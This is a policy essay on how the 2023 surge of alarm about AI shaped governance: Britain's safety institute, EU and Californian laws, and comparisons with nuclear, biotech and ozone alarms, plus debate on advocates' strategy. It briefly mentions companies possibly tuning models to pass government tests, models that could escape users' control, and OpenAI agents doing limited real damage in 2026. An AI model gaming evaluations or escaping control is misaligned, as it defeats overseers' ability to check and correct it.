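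Expectations from before the surge give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. Oliver Habryka and Nate Soares, who had both worked on AI risk for years, compared theirs with events after the Bletchley summit in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (2023). Habryka found the world grappling with advanced AI more than he had expected, and Soares said governments were giving the issue more lip service than he had predicted. Both doubted that anyone had yet committed to much. Their surprise suggests that this level of attention was not already coming, though both were pessimists and so fairly likely to be surprised.

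### How a British growth project became a safety institute

The British taskforce began as a plan in a review of defence and foreign policy. According to RUSI's *How Refreshing?*, Liz Truss, then prime minister, launched the review in September 2022 in response to competition from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Sunak's government published it on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out and nine days before the pause letter. The CBI, a business lobby, noted that the review's plans included a taskforce on AI foundation models (general-purpose models). The government announced the £100 million to pay for the taskforce six weeks after the review was published.

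When the UK government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, it gave safety as only one of several aims. The next day, Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, interpreted growth as the main motive. The government promised safety largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it. A white paper on AI regulation that March had included only a few words on existential risk.

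On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, which would now develop approaches to AI safety that could inform other countries.

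TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite discussion of the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release.

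The declaration sounds like the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published that on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since organisers collect signatures before they publish, or the sources may have merged two memories. The official statement confirms that existential threats came up at the meeting, so the warnings are linked to it either way. But the extinction statement was published too late to have caused the companies' promise or the idea of a summit. The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google are more likely causes.

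The extinction statement may still have helped Sunak win support for the plan. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). In a speech that month, he announced the companies' promise of access and linked it directly to the alarm, saying "The very pioneers of AI are warning us". The government had been talking about productivity eight weeks before it appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce on 18 June. In UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth described his mission as supercharging the field of AI safety.

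The surge got Britain a promise of access to AI models, but the companies influenced the terms more than the surge did. Officials asked for the models' weights, which were the companies' most valuable property, and the companies refused. The government dropped the request once it realised it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface. Officials also worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. TIME describes a compromise in which the companies kept no logs and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models, for example by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

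Sunak is the main rival explanation. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, says in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief that time to act was limited. Sunak argues in an interview, *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott 2026), that a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the system. Neither man is neutral, since Clifford worked for Sunak and Sunak now has advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft.

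A comparison with other countries still supports them. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists seven later institutes and calls Britain's the only well-resourced one. The warnings reached all those governments, so they were not enough to produce a well-resourced institute. Britain also had DeepMind, which Clifford says gave politicians access to leading researchers, and its government had some expertise of its own. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), one of the institute's founders had by then advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years, which would put his arrival a few months before ChatGPT's release.

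Without the surge, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce that bought computing power and ran pilots in hospitals and schools. Creating an institute to test models for dangerous abilities required both alarm about AI risk and a prime minister inclined to act on it.

### Policies already under way

The surge explains very little of the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department imposed them on 7 October 2022, 54 days before the release of ChatGPT, because it was worried about Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. When it tightened the rules a year later, it was largely trying to stop sales of chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits.

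The chip controls may even have contributed to one of the surge's results, the agreement at Bletchley. Clifford told ChinaTalk that China was willing to talk in November 2023 because it felt far behind, at a time when the controls seemed to be working. He doubted that a summit the following May would have produced even that thin agreement. He may have been too pessimistic, since China also backed the declaration at New Delhi in 2026, but that summit's subject was much broader.

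The surge cannot have caused NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework, which was published on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Congress had ordered the framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST had circulated two drafts during 2022. But NIST's experience with the framework made the agency an obvious place to put the US AI Safety Institute that November.

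The EU's AI Act was also well advanced before the surge, and only its special duties for the most capable models were developed during it. At the United Nations, Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 but did not appoint one until October 2023. The scientific panel that resulted from the body's advice is therefore harder to credit to the surge, although the three-year delay suggests that the surge helped.

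| Result | Dependence on the surge | Main reason | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls of 2022 | Low | They predate ChatGPT | None for the original rules; for later ones, official papers citing the 2023 warnings |
| NIST's risk framework | Low | Congress ordered it two years earlier | Major changes to the text after November 2022 |
| British institute | High | The taskforce turned to safety within weeks of the warnings | Cabinet papers from before 22 March 2023 planning tests for dangerous abilities |
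| American institute | Partial | NIST already worked on AI risk, but had no institute for testing frontier models | NIST plans from 2022 for such tests, which would make it low |
| Summits and the network of institutes | High | Sunak proposed the first summit during the surge | Earlier plans for a similar summit |
| Company safety policies | Partial | Leading companies had begun the work; others acted when governments asked | Dated internal drafts |
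| Biden's executive order | Partial | The White House was already working on discrimination and privacy, but the reporting rule addressed catastrophic risk | A draft from before March 2023 with a compute threshold |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Partial | The bill existed, but the upper tier did not | Negotiators' notes crediting ChatGPT's popularity and not the warnings |
| State frontier safety laws | High | An affiliate of the group behind the extinction statement backed the first bill | A similar Californian draft from 2022 |
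| UN panel and dialogue | Partial | The idea of an advisory body dates from 2020 | UN papers showing a firm date for appointing the body before the surge |

Of the outcomes rated as highly dependent on the surge, the state laws have the least certain rating. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, when models were much more capable than GPT-4, and legislators might have acted even if the 2023 surge had never happened. But they had a text to build on only because SB 1047 had already been through the legislature.

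### 2026 as a test

Governments had new reasons to worry in 2026. CSIS traces Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity to Mythos, a model that Anthropic said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to trusted partners through Project Glasswing. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and OpenAI soon showed a model with similar abilities to selected companies and agencies. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave members of Congress a concrete reason to ask for more testing and better containment.

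Mythos and the summer's incidents explain the motive for the new policies better than the surge does. The surge could still have affected how governments responded, because by then they had institutes, agreements and laws to use.

Britain clearly used people and institutions it already had. Elliott reports that Anthropic submitted Mythos to the British institute for evaluation. Henry de Zoete, now one of the institute's directors, had led its creation while he was Sunak's adviser, according to UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*. He returned to government as an AI adviser in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. The European Commission could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 because the AI Act already contained duties for the most capable models, a legal basis that an improvised response would have lacked.

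The American evidence is mixed. Most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so CSIS regards the June order as largely an extension of existing practice to more agencies. But the administration, which borrowed the practice of early access from CAISI, did not put CAISI in charge. It assigned the Treasury to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software and gave the president's chief of staff a role in deciding which models the order covers. It also restricted two of Anthropic's models that month using export controls, a power much older than the surge.

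The American institute's history suggests how long improvising would have taken. It signed its first testing agreements nine months after the Biden administration announced it. At that pace, a centre founded in April 2026 would have signed its first in January 2027. Frightened officials would probably have moved faster. Sunak got a promise of access in one meeting, though his staff then had to work out what it meant. Clifford also told TIME that before 2023 governments lacked the established channels with OpenAI and Anthropic that they had with each other.

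Without the surge, the Trump administration would probably still have asked for early access to AI models, but it would have had fewer people who knew how to test them, and companies would have been less used to allowing such tests. These gains from the surge made less difference in Washington than they could have, because senior officials paid little attention to the experts they had.

### What the lasting results have in common

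Whether a result survived seems to depend more on having an official body with its own budget or statute than on low cost or the companies' consent. Many of the surviving results, including the testing institutes and the scientific reports, are inexpensive and voluntary, but neither quality guaranteed survival. Anthropic's pledge to pause was voluntary and cost governments nothing, but the company dropped it within three years. Biden's reporting rule cost little to obey, and it disappeared with his order. The EU's duties for the most capable models are compulsory and can be expensive to meet, yet they survived an attempt to simplify the law.

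Licensing, a pause and an international agency would all have been costly, but governments never adopted them, so they can't show whether a costly measure would last. Their failure does suggest that a few months of alarm were not enough to build something large from nothing. The surge worked mostly by redirecting projects that already had staff, money or a place on the legislative calendar. The British taskforce became a safety institute, and Europe's bill on the uses of AI gained a chapter on models. The institute later received priority access to a computing network that the British government had funded in March 2023 to support innovation, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

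Kingdon's theory of policy windows emphasises proposals that specialists have prepared in advance. In London and Brussels, safety advocates benefited at least as much from organisations and bills that others had created for different purposes. The main exception is California, where Scott Wiener had no existing bill to redirect and needed two attempts to get a law enacted.

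## Earlier technological alarms and what they left behind

Atomic weapons, genetic engineering, nuclear power, ozone depletion and engineered influenza caused alarms much like the 2023 surge. In most of these cases people asked for drastic measures and got smaller ones, or got what they asked for much later. The results range from a treaty that nearly every country has joined to research rules that the US government keeps rewriting.

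### Events that focus attention

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland's conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) limits the term to disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests that harm is coming, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell until later how much it mattered. In his own research, he looked for effects in the two years after an event.

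A focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't guarantee new policy. As in Kingdon's account, it mostly helps ideas that already exist. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, before any commission had investigated the attacks. Conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were easy to legislate.

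The 2023 surge does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because ChatGPT's release was not a disaster and the warnings were about the future. It was closer to what Kingdon calls a symbol, which reinforces a worry people already vaguely feel. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition better because it happened at a particular time and had a victim.

### Atomic weapons

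The atomic bomb caused the most harm before governments responded, and it led to the most ambitious proposals. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. Scientists who had worked on the bomb were already warning of an arms race. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, under which a United Nations authority would own all the world's uranium and thorium and do all the dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain much by seizing those on its territory.

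According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946, removed the Security Council veto over atomic matters and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, which would have let the United States learn Soviet secrets while giving up little, and then withdraw. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse, destroying all atomic bombs within three months and keeping the veto. At the vote in December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

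Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The number of nuclear weapons then rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. *Baruch Plan*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that the failed plan established the basic principles of the later system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The connection is fairly loose, because the 1946 report behind the plan rejected inspection as a method of control and the IAEA now relies on inspection, according to a history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

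### Two alarms in biology

Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, became practical in 1973. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* recounts that a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg soon called for an international moratorium on such research. Nobody had been hurt, but according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, people feared that researchers might accidentally create deadly pathogens. The biologist Matthew Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that some 150 people, 16 of them journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how the work could resume.

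The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee for safety guidelines four months before Asilomar, so the conference gave direction to an existing official process, much as the 2023 warnings did for the British taskforce. The NIH issued the guidelines in 1976, and they bound institutions that took its money. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none of them. The memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, has chapters on these bills. The NIH loosened its guidelines as experience made the danger look smaller.

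An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which protects their authority as well as the public. The criticism is partly fair, but scientists did stop the experiments for several months even though doing so set back their own careers somewhat, and no AI company did the same in 2023.

In 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Critics feared that an accident, or someone copying the work to do harm, could start a pandemic. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold details, then relented. In October 2014, after mishaps with other pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments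 of this kind. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of proposals to fund such work.

A stricter policy on gain-of-function research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but they took almost 15 months. Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* reports that the 2026 policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in certain ways. The policy also relies less on a fixed list of pathogens and more on the risk of each experiment. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological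 Research* (2025) criticised the older rules for relying on self-reporting, though the same administration has been more tolerant of self-policing by AI companies.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. By all accounts the accident killed nobody. Board members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later told the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, that by April and May many in the industry saw that they needed to help one another with safety. They admitted they had equated safety with obeying regulations. Utilities founded INPO that December, about nine months after the accident. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, says industry leaders formed it in less than six months, perhaps because he dates its formation from an earlier stage.

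INPO evaluates plants, trains staff and analyses problems. The publisher of Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the "surprising success" of self-regulation in the industry. The title suggests that self-regulation worked because an accident at one plant could ruin the business of all the others. AI companies may have a similar interest in one another's safety, but none of their frontier safety policies provides for inspection by a rival. INPO also works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, although several start-ups are reluctant to join, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

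Wallace counts 100 new plants cancelled after the accident and no new licence for 32 years. Birkland is sceptical that the accident caused the industry's decline. He cites the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, who found that nuclear power was effectively finished as an option by 1974. By then the friendly arrangement between the industry and Congress had collapsed, and an agency set up mainly to regulate nuclear power soon replaced one that had promoted it.

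Birkland also compares the nuclear industry's behaviour with that of oil companies after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. Pictures of oiled birds in Alaska made oil executives less willing to appear before Congress. Nuclear executives, with no visible damage to explain, appeared readily and argued that their layers of protection had worked, so an accident can give an argument to the industry as well as to its critics.

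### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans a few years later, but European producers and governments resisted controls.

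Governments laid the main diplomatic groundwork for protecting the ozone layer before the most alarming evidence appeared. In March 1985, 28 countries joined the Vienna Convention, agreeing to share information and opening the way to a protocol with binding controls. Two months later, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American and Japanese satellites had missed the hole because their software rejected such low readings as errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

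Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, says in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists then treated the hole as an anomaly with no proven cause, so the treaty was preventive action based on a theory. Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came only after the signing. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, replies that the hole focused policymakers' attention, especially because it was unexpected. Both can be right, since ministers may act on a frightening picture before scientists can explain it.

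The public was less alarmed than one might expect. In an American poll taken a few months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, ozone depletion ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. Late in 1986 the United States had begun to suggest a 95 per cent cut in CFC production, as the environmental scientist Donella Meadows reported at the time, but the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their consumption by the end of the century. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, which governments used to expand the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90 and to phase out CFCs.

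### The cases side by side

| Alarm | Main fear | Harm before the response | What advocates wanted | What resulted | Time taken | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | Arms race and nuclear war | Two cities destroyed | International ownership of dangerous nuclear work | IAEA, 1957 | 12 years from Hiroshima | IAEA inspections |
| Recombinant DNA | Accidental creation of pathogens | None known | Moratorium, then safety rules | NIH guidelines, 1976 | About 2 years from the call for a moratorium | Guidelines in looser form |
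| Three Mile Island | A worse reactor accident | Partial meltdown, no known deaths | Safer operation and stricter oversight | INPO, 1979, and new federal rules | 9 months to INPO | INPO, with some start-ups reluctant to join |
| Ozone depletion | Cancer and damage to crops | Ozone loss over Antarctica, cause unproven | A cut of up to 95 per cent in CFCs | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years from the theory, 28 months from the hole | A much stricter treaty |
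| Engineered influenza | Pandemic from an accident or misuse | None known from these experiments | Limits on experiments and publication | Funding pause, 2014; review rules, 2017 | 3 years to the pause, 6 to the rules | The 2026 funding ban, which replaced the review rules |
| AI after 2023 | Mass death through misuse or loss of control | None on that scale | Licensing, a pause, an international agency | Testing institutes, company policies, EU and state laws | 8 months to the first institute, 17 to the EU's AI Act | Most of these, but not Biden's reporting rule |

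The measured time between a warning and the response to it depends heavily on the starting date. The ozone treaty looks slow if we count from the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but quick if we count from the discovery of the ozone hole. AI has a similar problem, because researchers had been warning about its risks long before 2023.

Five cases are also too few to separate causes, since even three yes-or-no conditions, such as visible harm, a modest proposal and a cheap substitute, can combine in eight ways. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic episode as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, and try to learn more from the decisions along the way than from the outcome. The cases have also influenced one another. OpenAI's founders had the IAEA in mind when they proposed an agency for AI, so the two proposals are similar partly because one imitated the other.

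The choice of cases creates a larger bias, because people remember the alarms that produced lasting institutions. Suppose there were 20 alarms and only five produced a lasting institution. A historian who studied only those five would find a success rate of 100 per cent, when the real rate was 25 per cent.

Alarm about nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of molecules, led to no equivalent of the IAEA or INPO. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that tiny machines able to copy themselves might destroy the living world. Campaigners then asked for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. Governments mostly adapted existing rules on chemicals, cosmetics and food, and spent far more on developing the technology than on controlling it. The self-copying machines never appeared, so the lack of special rules for them did no obvious harm.

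### Harm, ambition and substitutes

The evidence that visible harm speeds up binding rules is mixed. Three Mile Island offers some support, because new federal rules followed within a few years. But Hiroshima caused far more harm and led to no binding control for over a decade, while governments agreed on the ozone treaty before anyone had proved what was causing the damage. Nanotechnology had no disaster and few new rules, which fits the theory but could equally mean that there was little to regulate. Birkland's more modest claim, that an event can accelerate a trend, fits these cases better. The EU and California both passed AI laws without a disaster, while Congress had passed no such law even after the attack on Hugging Face.

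In a second pattern, an ambitious proposal fails and a narrower body survives. The Baruch Plan failed and the IAEA survived, and the outcome for the proposed AI agency looks similar so far. Nanotechnology doesn't fit the pattern, because the moratorium failed and no narrower body took its place. Biology doesn't fit either. Scientists observed Berg's ambitious moratorium, probably because it was short, the field was small and most laboratories needed public grants. The narrow influenza review rules lasted less than nine years before a stricter policy replaced them. Even where the pattern holds, it offers little comfort, since the IAEA was founded after the arms race it might have prevented had begun.

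The ozone case is the main evidence that cheap substitutes make agreement easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, patented a process for making a leading alternative in 1980. Grundmann writes that five firms in four countries dominated production and that switching caused little disruption. But substitutes did not end the opposition, and in 1987 DuPont's representatives still told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, describes a "chicken-and-egg situation" in which companies had little reason to develop substitutes without the threat of regulation.

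Nanotechnology shows that the availability of a substitute is not enough to bring about a ban either. Sunscreen manufacturers could have gone back to larger particles, but small ones were not banned as a result. Substitution is difficult in AI because companies compete to have the most capable model. A less capable model may be adequate for many customers, but not for a developer trying to stay ahead.

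In each of the successful cases, somebody could also penalize those who refused to cooperate. The NIH could withhold grants, the nuclear regulator could withhold licences, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Withholding grants would do little to AI companies that pay for their own training. The EU has more leverage over them because it can keep a model off its market.

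## Whether the opening was squandered or the alarm overreached

In 2023 safety advocates had expert knowledge, friends inside the leading AI companies, access to a few governments and some months of public attention, but they could not withhold grants, licences or markets from the companies. Some critics think they used these advantages too timidly and stayed too close to the companies. Others think they pushed for binding rules too soon, before most people could see any harm. By December 2026 enough had happened to test much of both arguments.

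### The case that advocates were too timid

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of forum posts by a researcher who had helped to promote responsible scaling policies, describes a plan that many advocates were following in 2024. They thought a halt to AI development was out of reach, so they hoped companies would promise to stop if their models became truly dangerous. Researchers would then use the extra time, and the AI systems themselves, to work out how to make much more powerful AI safe. They gave the least thought to turning that work into policies, and many expected to improvise. One commenter objected that this was the plan of a particular research centre, Constellation, and that other parts of the field had other plans.

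The plan relied heavily on Anthropic as a place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a source of influence. By 2026, according to *Have we already lost?*, the company employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and the field barely existed independently of it. Commenters called the second claim exaggerated. The commitments had turned out weaker than the researcher had hoped, at Anthropic and even more so at its competitors. AI had progressed quickly, the more ambitious research programmes had mostly not succeeded, and the US government had become openly hostile to "AI safety".

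In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) places the mistake much earlier, arguing that two decades of warnings about superintelligence mainly persuaded ambitious people to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI within months. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Advocates also steadily supplied the companies with talented recruits.

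Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen with governments. He thinks that if advocates convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, Washington will develop it for the military. He also complains that advocates agree on little beyond slowing down. Some want companies to meet safety benchmarks, which others think give false comfort, and some want export controls to keep China behind, while others want a treaty with China.

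Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of a halt, and a co-author identified only as Gabe accused others who favoured a halt of lying about their views. In a forum post written soon after Anthropic published its scaling policy, they wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop but publicly supported milder measures that seemed feasible. They also thought this was bad strategy, because when experts who favour a halt keep quiet, companies can present a halt as extreme and their own policies as the sensible middle.

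A reply to the post gave an example from the Senate hearing of May 2023. Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear. Altman then described a much vaguer danger than extinction, saying he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

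Campaigners who want a mass movement draw a similar lesson from SB 1047. Its backers proposed a fairly moderate bill and weakened it further, but most of the industry still fought it and Newsom vetoed it. If moderation does not win companies over, these campaigners argue, advocates might as well ask for what they really want and build support for it in unions, churches and town meetings.

The complaints are strongest when combined. Advocates who depend on the goodwill of AI companies will hesitate to tell the public that the companies should stop. Without public support, the advocates cannot make the companies keep their promises. Anthropic's pledge to pause was central to the 2024 plan, and the company could drop it in February 2026 without breaking a law or facing a large public campaign.

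### What advocates got through ministers and companies

The obvious reply is that this quiet, well-connected work produced most of what survives from 2023. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with well-known safety advocates for both the British institute and the first summit. He says this method worked so well at the time because politicians knew they did not understand AI and urgently wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates could do so better than almost anyone else, and their explanations came with warnings.

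A mass movement could hardly have produced a testing institute by November 2023, eight months after the surge began. Small organisations also did much of the work on state laws. Two of the groups behind SB 1047 later sponsored SB 53 without large street protests. Advocates therefore did not waste the opening by working with elites, though they may have been wrong to do so little else. Leicht blames the early decision to be an elite movement for the weak public support that safety policy had by 2025. The method also worked only briefly, because within two years politicians believed that they understood AI and could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

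The charge of dishonesty is less convincing than the charge of neglecting the public. One commenter pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without lying, unless they deny wanting $20. That comparison fits campaigners better than chief executives, who owe legislators a frank account of how dangerous they think their product is. Another commenter doubted that most people at Open Philanthropy or in company safety teams believed that all progress should stop. If so, they were not hiding that belief. By the time Leahy and Gabe wrote, hundreds of experts and executives had signed a statement with the word "extinction" in it. Many signatories did not say what policy followed from the statement, but that is a narrower fault than dishonesty.

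Landau-Taylor's history of the companies is plausible, but most of it concerns events before 2023. It suggests that advocates should have been more careful about inspiring competitors, and offers much less evidence about how they used the surge. His forecast about governments has proved partly right. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead, and his officials adopted a word that writers on AI risk had made famous. But the government has not taken over frontier research, and private companies still build the models that its testing centre examines.

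Landau-Taylor also argues that buying time is useless when a country's institutions are getting worse, because a later government will handle the danger less well than the present one. A reply to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum says that dangerous AI would probably do some limited damage first, and slower development would leave more time to notice and correct mistakes. The events of summer 2026 fit the reply better, since OpenAI's agents did real but limited damage and the company found and fixed serious flaws in its systems during an 11-day halt. Landau-Taylor had spent years around the community he criticises, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong noted. But he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he has less reason than that community to value a few extra years.

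### The case that the alarm came too early

Leicht's 2024 essay makes the best case for the opposite view, partly because he accepts that the dangers may be real. He objects to the timing. In 2023 advocates wanted rules for models that could escape their users' control or help with a major cyber-attack or a biological weapon, but no such models existed yet. Leicht thinks seeking rules this early had three bad effects.

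The first was on credibility. To justify strict rules before any harm has occurred, an advocate has to describe the harm vividly. Organisations usually qualified their warnings carefully, but busy officials remembered the frightening scenario and forgot the qualifications. Leicht gave the example of AI-designed pathogens, which some decision-makers came to regard as much more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that current models offered limited help, those who had stressed the danger lost some of their authority. He worried that officials would then ignore a better-founded warning.

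Leicht's second point is that early rules burden companies immediately but bring benefits much later. A company has to hire staff and file reports this year, while voters may never notice a disaster that did not happen. That makes such rules unpopular even if they are wise. His third point is that safety advocates trying to save the AI Act or pass SB 1047 joined coalitions with groups that had other objections to AI, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Opponents could then dismiss everyone involved as people who simply wanted to slow technology down. When advocates agreed with the leading developers about testing, other critics accused them of helping those developers capture the regulator.

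By 2025 Leicht thought the political position had become even worse. Republicans associated AI safety with Joe Biden, but Democrats did not care enough about it to defend it. Safety policy would therefore suffer when Democrats lost without benefiting when they won. The economist Tyler Cowen had already declared the AI safety movement dead in a May 2024 Bloomberg column, just after a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI that put far more emphasis on innovation than on catastrophe.

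Leicht thought advocates should instead have used the first opening to concentrate on getting the testing institutes proper funding and a basis in law. Few companies objected to a testing institute, and it could build expertise and a reputation that would matter when the danger became more obvious. His argument is strong, because three years after the surge neither the British nor the American institute had a statute of its own, and the American one had received no noticeable budget increase.

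### Whether talk of extinction displaced other concerns

Other critics thought the alarm excessive for a different reason. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in 2023 that talk of extinction helped large companies and distracted from harm that people were already doing with AI. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes the milder claim that people may have reached their views on extinction in good faith, but others exploit those views for different purposes.

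In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. Every group was more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The result counts against the idea that worrying more about catastrophe makes people worry less about other harms from AI. But experiments with headlines cannot show whether ministers with limited time neglected discrimination because extinction was on the agenda.

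The evidence from government action is mixed. The European Union delayed its rules on AI in recruitment but not those for the most capable models, which gives the critics some support. But in the middle of the period Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination, which NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls one of the most sweeping in the country. Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote the law, won a seat in Congress in 2026 with help from Public First, a political fund set up by people worried about AI safety. In that race, people who fear catastrophe funded support for a politician known for work on a more ordinary harm.

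The claim that extinction talk served the largest companies is also too broad. OpenAI's president gave millions of dollars to a campaign against stricter rules, and would have had little reason to if the company's leaders had still expected fear of AI to protect them from competitors. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution and has funded the campaign's opponents. But the state laws it supported apply mainly to companies as large as itself, so they give it little protection from smaller ones.

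### The industry's political money

The main evidence for the organised opposition Leicht describes is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, eleven months after the veto of SB 1047. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

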